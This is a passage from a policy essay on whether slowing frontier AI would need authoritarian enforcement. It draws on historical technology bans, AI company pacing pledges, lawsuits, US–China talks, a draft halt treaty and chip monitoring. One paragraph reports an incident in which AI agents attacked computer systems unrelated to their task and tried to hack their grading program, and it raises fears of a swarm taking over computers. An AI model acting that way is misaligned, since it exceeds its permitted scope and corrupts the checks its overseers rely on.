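| Open-air nuclear tests | Narrow | Low | High | Since 1963 | Members complied; France and China stayed out |
| All nuclear tests | Narrow | Low | High | Since 1998 | Only North Korea is known to have tested |
| Swedish bomb | Narrow | Low | High | Since 1968 | Held |
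| South African bomb | Narrow | Low | Low | Since 1989 | South Africa dismantled six bombs |
| Biological weapons | Narrow | Low | No real enforcer | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Heritable gene editing | Narrow | Medium | Varies | Since 2003 in China, 2015 in the US | One known offender |
| South Korean and Taiwanese bombs | Narrow | Medium | Medium | Since 1976 and 1988 | Held |
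| Chemical weapons | Narrow | Low, but high for Syria | Medium | Since 1997 | Members destroyed declared stocks; some cheated |
| Syria's reactor | Narrow | High | Low | Since 2007 | Syria never rebuilt it |
| US encryption exports | Medium | Low | High | Until 2000 | Slowed companies but not free software |
| CFCs | Medium | Medium | High | Since 1987 | Almost complete |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Wide | Low | Low | About 250 years | Little gun violence, but many guns |
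| Guns in Japan since 1945 | Wide | Medium | Low, later high | Since 1945 | Mostly held |
| Alcohol in the US | Wide | Medium | High | 1920–33 | Drinking fell, then partly recovered |
| Illegal drugs | Wide | High | Varies | Since 1961 | About 300 million users a year |
| Opium in Communist China and Taliban Afghanistan | Wide | High | Low | About 30 years; since 2022 | Nearly ended |
| Iraqi bomb | Wide | High | Low | 1981–2003 | Programme ended in 1991, but war followed |
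| Iranian bomb | Wide | High | Low | Since 2002 | No bomb, but inspectors have lost track of the uranium |
| North Korean bomb | Wide | High | Low | Since 1992 | Failed |

Only the last four rows combine wide reach, high severity and low accountability. That count means little by itself, because a different choice of cases would change it. Reach mostly depended on how many people could do the forbidden thing, and severity on how badly the holdouts wanted to do it. Banning alcohol meant policing a whole country, even though alcohol has no strategic value, while nuclear inspections affect few people. Iraq, Iran and North Korea are exceptions on reach, because sanctions and wars hurt millions of people who could not have built a bomb.

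### Who can do it, and who would notice

Enforcement usually stayed narrow when few actors were able to pursue the technology. Germany, for example, had to deal with only four energy companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) similarly finds that agreements between states are more likely to succeed when fewer countries need to cooperate. American and Soviet arms treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to agree on them. North Korea fits this pattern least well, since other governments had only one country to stop and still failed.

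A chokepoint also helps, because enforcers can watch a few suppliers instead of every user. NIH grants, CFC factories and the ingredients of LSD were all chokepoints. The strongest counterexample is Pakistan, which built a bomb despite export controls because it was determined and had time to find other sellers and learn to make parts itself.

If outsiders can see a violation from a distance, enforcers don't need to search anyone's premises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why this matters so much between rivals. In its model, inspections with enough access to catch cheating may also show the inspecting side how to win a war, so for some pairs of rivals no level of inspection is acceptable.

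Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms talks between the world wars. France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could observe. They say Iraq later obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

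Spies may have been less reliable than this suggests. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the 1922 naval treaty. Detecting a violation also doesn't necessarily stop it. For years before the Taliban returned to power in 2021, the United Nations mapped Afghan poppy fields by satellite while farmers kept planting them.

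How closely rivals inspect each other also depends on their past relations. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make arms control possible by making the future less certain. States that used to rely on informal understandings then choose lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected to be deceived risk an agreement with intensive verification. Two pairs of countries might therefore need very different inspections for the same technology.

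### What people give up

Substitutes made several halts easier. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and Sweden could count on American help. Embryo editing fits this pattern less well. Most couples have safer options, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and investors have since put money into the technology.

Low demand helps too, but a technology can be very valuable to society without being worth much to anyone who could build it. AI Impacts, a group that studies how societies treat new technologies, gives two examples besides nuclear power in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* One is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which the group thinks could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. The other is deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine, which might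 have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing such trials during the pandemic led to at least 100,000 deaths and at least a trillion dollars in losses. Ethics boards and professional norms were enough to hold companies back. But Pfizer could not have charged for most of the lives it would have saved by finishing sooner. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who would have gained.

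Norms can also give way quickly. Scientists avoided publishing on climate engineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. But outdoor experiments remained rare. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organisation.

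Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best evidence that a halt can be enforced lightly despite strong demand. The owners valued their reactors enough to go to court, but they closed the plants anyway, because a large company with a fixed site cannot easily defy a government.

The next feature is how much a country would gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each like to raise tariffs while the other keeps them low. The further a treaty cuts tariffs, the more a country gains by breaking it, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain only a 37 percent cut. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to other treaties where each side is tempted to cheat.

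Time also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of an AI pause between the United States and China, finds that an agreement holds only while each side still has time to respond to the other's secret progress. A few illegal cylinders of CFCs gave nobody a decisive lead. China's halt to nuclear testing is harder to explain this way, since more tests would have helped it build better warheads. But China would probably have lost something by testing, because other countries would have noticed and might have resumed their own tests.

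### Fear of the technology and fear of each other

Most successful treaties began with a danger that several governments took seriously. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made it easier to agree on limiting CFCs, as fallout had for the test ban. Public campaigns often turned such worries into policy, as in Germany after Fukushima. Campaigns did not always need a disaster. GM food had not caused one in Europe, but many shoppers there had lost confidence in food regulators after mad cow disease.

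Fear of a weapon is not enough to make states give it up, though. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them because they are also far more useful. Restraint in war usually depends on each side expecting the other to retaliate in kind, and it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding.

The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this pattern poorly. The danger of epidemics was well known, but many of the programme's scientists believed the Americans were building the same weapons. When governments fear a rival more than the technology, a shared danger can lead them to develop it faster.

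### Forgotten restraint and easy treaties

In *Paths Untaken*, an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas (2022) argues that people judge how often restraint works from a poor sample, because they notice the dangerous weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, and several governments abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust.

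Maas adds that people who do hear of an abandoned technology tend to assume it would never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and he acknowledges that cost or doubts about viability were often reasons for the decision. In other cases, the technology was abandoned because politicians worried about risk, their reputation or a treaty, or because officials were fighting each other.

But his list is too broad. It includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that went uninvented for thousands of years because nobody thought of it, which isn't restraint. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries surely mattered more. He also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan that historians no longer believe happened. There are probably more forgotten cases of restraint than most people think, but we can't tell how many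 from his list.

A successful ban can also look unnecessary because it prevents the damage that would have justified it. If factories had kept making CFCs, that damage would now be obvious. And halting a technology may make it look unprofitable. Reactors initially became cheaper as companies built more of them, according to AI Impacts, but when construction slowed, the industry learned less and costs stayed high. Someone looking at those costs today might conclude that nuclear power never had a future and that regulation made no difference.

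The opposite mistake is to give a treaty credit for what its members would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less can avoid making more mistakes by switching to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose treaties they expect to keep. The second American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, allowed a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons.

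They put the Montreal Protocol in the same category, noting that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. That view was reasonable in 1996 but is less convincing now that member countries have eliminated almost all CFC production, despite a busy black market.

Downs and colleagues are probably right that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement, but that enforcement does not have to be authoritarian. Their best examples are the World Trade Organization, which made it easier for members to retaliate against unfair trade barriers, and the European Union, which strengthened its court. Both punish member governments through procedures that those governments agreed to and can change.

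### Muddling along

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay by Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' case studies, replies to Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose. Regulation held back the US nuclear power industry while the rest of society carried on, and no reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. Heninger suggests that someone in 1978 who was told this would happen might have expected the cause to be a nuclear war or a police state. He thinks regulation could hold back AI in the same way.

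The American reactor gap is a weak example, because falling demand caused much of it. Heninger argues more convincingly that innovation needs skilled people, investors and reliable laws in the same place, so when regulation crushes an industry in one country, it doesn't simply move to the least cautious one. Copying an existing technology is much easier, which supports stopping a technology before anyone has built it. The argument is less reassuring about AI software, which people can copy in minutes once it exists.

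He also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because either would need each new generation to believe in it. He concedes that most of his evidence covers halts of about 50 years and is of little use for judging a thousand-year halt.

One reader pointed out that he had left out failed bans on alcohol, drugs and file-sharing, and suggested that these products are easier to make in secret than nuclear power. The table supports this explanation. Another reader expected cheap drones and computer chips to let governments police things they never could before, which would make history a poor guide to what a ban might involve.

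A third compared how long reactors and AI models take to earn money. A reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, while a company can train and sell an AI model within a year, so governments would find it harder to give up AI. Heninger answered that few policymakers expected AI to transform economic growth. That answer is weaker now because governments expect much more from AI.

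Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, takes the opposite view of history. In *Containment for AI*, he describes it as close to a law that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads. But people rarely call a technology foundational unless it has spread, so his examples were bound to fit. Spreading can also take a long time, as when Istanbul did not get a Turkish-language press until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. And many scattered inventors and workshops developed older technologies such as electric power, whereas a few very rich companies build frontier AI.

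### The general and strategic claims

Not every halt needs authoritarian enforcement. The recombinant DNA pause, the German phase-out and the end of CFCs all happened without it, even though demand was not weak in any of them.

The strategic claim, that only authoritarian enforcement can stop a technology with large military or economic advantages, is also false as stated, though the evidence against it is weaker. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan had serious reasons to want nuclear weapons but gave up pursuing them without mass policing. Harsher enforcement doesn't reliably work better, either. It failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program, just as light enforcement failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons program.

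None of these successes, though, involved a great power that agreed, under light enforcement, to do without a technology it lacked and thought decisive. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan expected American protection, and China already had a nuclear arsenal when it stopped testing. The Soviet Union refused to forgo nuclear weapons it did not yet have when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946.

This gives little support to the strategic claim, because nobody has successfully used authoritarian enforcement against a great power either. No historical case shows what would make the United States and China give up a technology that both considered decisive.

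Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Past projects often took years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. He was writing in 2022, and public dislike can grow quickly. Whether enforcement of an AI halt could stay light would depend on several things:

- **Number of developers.** Enforcement could stay narrow while only a few companies and governments can build a dangerous model.
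- **Chips.** Governments would need to control the supply of advanced chips and know where existing ones are.
- **Visibility.** Inspectors would have to recognise forbidden work. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Scharre and Lamberth add that "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas".
- **Secrets.** Countries would have to let inspectors in without exposing military or commercial information.
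- **Substitutes.** People would give up less if they could keep using existing models. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if those models were already catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor their use as well, including on small groups of chips.
- **Gain from cheating.** If a single secret system could threaten the world, even a success rate as good as that of nuclear regulation would be too low.
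- **Shared fear.** Governments would have to worry more about what the technology might do than about a rival getting it first.

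## What proposals to slow frontier AI would enforce

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among them. Most of their proposals would bind only the few companies that build frontier models. At the other extreme, a draft treaty would register most of the world's AI chips, forbid some kinds of research and allow military attacks on violators. So whether a slowdown needs authoritarian enforcement depends heavily on which slowdown people mean.

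### Promises by the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better models, which then do the same. Amodei writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

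Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He says this does not mean halting training. The outside evaluators would be embedded in the company, with offices, badges and laptops, much like employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and in October it gave this kind of access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

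Altman answered the essay the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised to have them too. By mid-November OpenAI had agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the restraint applied to one model and lasted only weeks.

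Anthropic's next promises were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes them as first steps towards rules he wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says Anthropic will use the time mainly to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

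Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose it if it were a sham. Investors do not seem to have expected it to cost the company much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

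None of these promises carries a penalty. Amodei relies on reputation, especially among the engineers whom all the companies want to hire. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

The closest precedent is the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which also relied on peer pressure. But the biologists stopped the listed experiments completely, and within two years their main funder could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. Anthropic keeps using older models to improve its models during the 14 days, and it doesn't depend on a public funder. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. This slightly overstates the evaluators' position, because bank supervisors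 have legal authority, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had earlier resisted calls for a slowdown. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, and auditors could check a company's safety practices without slowing its research.

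### The antitrust suit

AI companies that agree to slow down have a legal problem that the biologists of 1974 did not, because the companies sell competing products. Six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the subscribers' claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying customers.

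If the subscribers win, a US court will have penalized companies for showing restraint. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a court may not accept safety as a justification. Amodei expected this kind of trouble, writing in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. ABC News reports that Altman saw no need to wait for one before working on safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

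A company can avoid the problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14 days, but then it bears the whole burden. It can also ask for a law that binds its competitors equally.

### Rules for American companies

The law that Amodei outlines would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. His most original proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. During that time a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, although the waiting period would not by itself prevent the company from releasing the model to customers.

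The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government had no such procedure in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

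Federal law would be a minimum, and states could set stricter rules. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points, although he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

This is close to the way the United States licenses drugs and nuclear reactors. Two government inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear power station, and few people consider this authoritarian. The rules would be light by all three measures of authoritarian enforcement, because they would reach only a few companies, the main penalty would be a refusal, and Congress could repeal them.

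These proposals might also be hard to apply. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland supports the power to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. But he expects disputes over individual models, since nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

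His group prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. A cap resembles the fixed electricity allowances in Germany's 2002 nuclear law. Enforcing a numerical limit leaves officials less to argue about than deciding whether a model is safe. They would still need to distinguish research from serving customers, because companies can do both on the same chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates how long these measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

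| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The figures for 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The delays are short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

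All these numbers come from one model, so Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Nobody has yet seen the process it models run its course, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the numbers are. But the reason the delays are short does not depend on the model's details. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 90-day wait would not provide that much time unless the agency extended it several times.

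A longer wait would face foreign competition. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a purely American slowdown could last about that long before a Chinese company caught up.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

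Such an order would bind the five defendants. They could appeal, and a judge could fine them for contempt if they disobeyed. Few past halts began with a court order. The closest example is probably the case that Australia and New Zealand brought against French nuclear tests in 1973. A halt ordered in San Francisco would be easy to enforce against companies with offices in California, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

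### Deals between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

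Neither country has promised to give up any AI development, so there is nothing yet to enforce. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. They signed the treaty against open-air nuclear tests less than two months later, although they had been negotiating over tests for years.

According to ABC News, Amodei's September plan ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because governments signed it readily but the Soviet Union easily violated it. An AI agreement, however, would mostly target criminals and terrorists, whom the American and Chinese governments both want to stop.

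A harder agreement would require both countries to test models for dangers such as hacking ability before release, possibly through a global standards body. Chemical weapons inspectors do roughly the same at civilian plants, where they can take samples without learning much about the owner's military plans. But someone who tests a model's hacking skills learns what it could do in a cyberattack, so both governments might refuse to give foreigners access to their best models.

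A joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest proposal to enforce. Amodei argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But a government can sign a cap without slowing down much, as the second American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms showed. A speed limit may also be harder to check than a complete stop. Inspectors can see that a data centre is idle, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to know which model had worked on which research.

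Being behind gives China another reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress unless it accepts a deal that restrains both countries. American threats worked on South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on American protection. China does not, and it is building its own chip industry partly to weaken such threats.

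The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development immediately, before other countries do, both to gain time and to convince China that the Americans are serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown, which the group calls "Plan A". Under this plan, nobody would build AI that could threaten human survival until developers knew with high confidence how to make it safe. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to "Plan B", which is to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race and try to slow China down by other means.

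President Nixon also moved first on biological weapons, but Soviet cheating did the United States little harm because it still had nuclear weapons. An American president who paused AI and then discovered a secret Chinese programme might have lost the lead that Plan B depends on. Plan A would therefore need much better inspection than the biological weapons treaty had, and need it early.

### A treaty for a global halt

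The most detailed proposal for a long halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025. The institute is an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Lifland lists the draft, under the label "Plan S", as another deal American negotiators could seek.

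The authors want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

The treaty measures a training run by the number of operations it uses:

- **Under 10<sup>22</sup> operations:** anyone may train a model without asking.
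- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>:** the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Over 10<sup>24</sup>:** no one may train a general-purpose model. Officials could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **Further training of existing models:** the limit is 10<sup>23</sup>.

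People could keep using existing models. But the upper limit on training computation is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much. Matthew Barnett thought the amount allowed under the limit might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. On his view, then, the limit would work only until someone learned to train that efficiently.

The treaty also restricts research because, by the authors' figures, developers each year need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of ability. After five years at that rate, a training run just under the limit would match one that uses about 240 times as many operations today. The authors say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They would therefore rather restrict a fairly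 small number of researchers now.

Members would ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling could continue. Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

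The authors count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The restrictions would affect many more people than a drug licence does but far fewer than Prohibition did, and they could be severe for those affected. Under the treaty, penalties would be proportionate to the offence, but the authors say they may need to be harsh. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

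They support the research ban with several precedents of varying quality. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and governments could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs. Another precedent, the American controls on encryption, is the closest to the AI case, but those controls failed to contain free software such as PGP.

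Chip owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and governments would update the list of chips at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Owners would need approval for every transfer. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

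A hobbyist with a few gaming computers would be well below the limit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level that needs approval and two years to reach the banned level. Most individuals would notice only that new models had stopped improving.

The treaty offers hesitant countries a bargain, much as the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear treaty did. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither the chips nor the machines to make them.

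An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. It could order a challenge inspection of any suspected site, and the government there would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council object. The draft treaty's version is weaker because every council member must agree to an inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites.

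The draft partly makes up for this by relying on spies and informants. Both countries would keep their intelligence operations and receive everything the inspectors learned. Members would offer asylum to anyone who revealed a violation, and to their families. This is one of the more promising parts, because defectors exposed both the Soviet germ programme and Taiwan's secret nuclear work when inspectors had not.

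A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether or not the target country was a member. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

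The proposal cites as precedents the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, but notes that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. A country that lost a data centre to such an attack might shut out inspectors, as Iran largely has, and hide its remaining chips. No sensible government would bomb American or Chinese data centres, so the two countries most able to build superintelligence would have the least to fear from this part of the treaty.

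The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Suggested conditions for ending it include broad agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work and a years-long record of solving related problems. Having such conditions makes the halt a moratorium rather than a ban. But it could last as long as California's moratorium on new reactors, since the treaty's conditions look even harder to meet.

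The proposal is also dated. It focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research, and it warns that later models would require more invasive controls. A year later, Amodei named AI's ability to build its successors as the main cause of faster progress. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what existing models do as well as stop people from training new ones.

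### The dispute over a full pause

Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes even a slowdown.

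A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the logic with invented numbers. In the example, a careful company thinks a fast race has an 80 percent chance of ending well if it leads, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral halt, but a much weaker one against a halt that binds all the leading companies, since no careless rival could then take the lead.

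Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. He thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even with a cautious law the United States would eventually have to choose between taking a large risk and letting China go first, which is the choice Amodei wants to avoid. The United States could avoid that choice only by reaching an agreement with China.

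The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver needed to stop, and that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing down to 50. After the 14-day promise, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. The delay estimates support his view that the step is small, but they can't settle whether catastrophe is close, which is his main disagreement with Amodei.

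Amodei has since sounded more open to a halt. In December he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. But he doubted such an agreement would last, and preferred measures such as national regulation and controls on chip exports.

He may well be right that it would not last. But his September essay said that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, and even a halt that collapsed after two years would provide that time. The halt would have to keep companies from stockpiling chips and better methods, though. Otherwise they could make up much of the lost time soon after it ended, as Nora Belrose warned in 2023.

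## Whether chip monitoring can stay narrow

Several past halts needed little enforcement because officials could watch a few factories or suppliers instead of a whole population. Frontier AI has a similar chokepoint because developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. While these conditions hold, inspectors can enforce a slowdown by visiting data centres rather than homes. Matthew Barnett assumes these conditions will not last when he argues that a long halt needs a police state.

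### The companies that make AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google designs its own with Broadcom. Both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

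*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, calls compute one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, partly because nobody can build a frontier model without it. The brief says governments can control where the chips go or have manufacturers change the hardware so that it limits or reports what it does.

Most of the chips are also in two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The American and Chinese governments could therefore inspect about four-fifths of that compute without a third government's permission.

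China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chip technology. American export controls have restricted its access to the best chips since 2022, and Huawei now designs AI chips that Chinese factories make without ASML's most advanced machines. China is still more exposed than the United States to a disruption in chip supplies, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*'s October issue. But Pakistan eventually got around nuclear export controls, and China has far more money and engineers than Pakistan did. A deal that China joined would be more durable, because inspectors could then visit Chinese chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

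Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the chips made in any twelve-month period will provide about three-fifths of all the capacity built by the end of that period. A register of only new chips would then include most of the world's capacity within a year.

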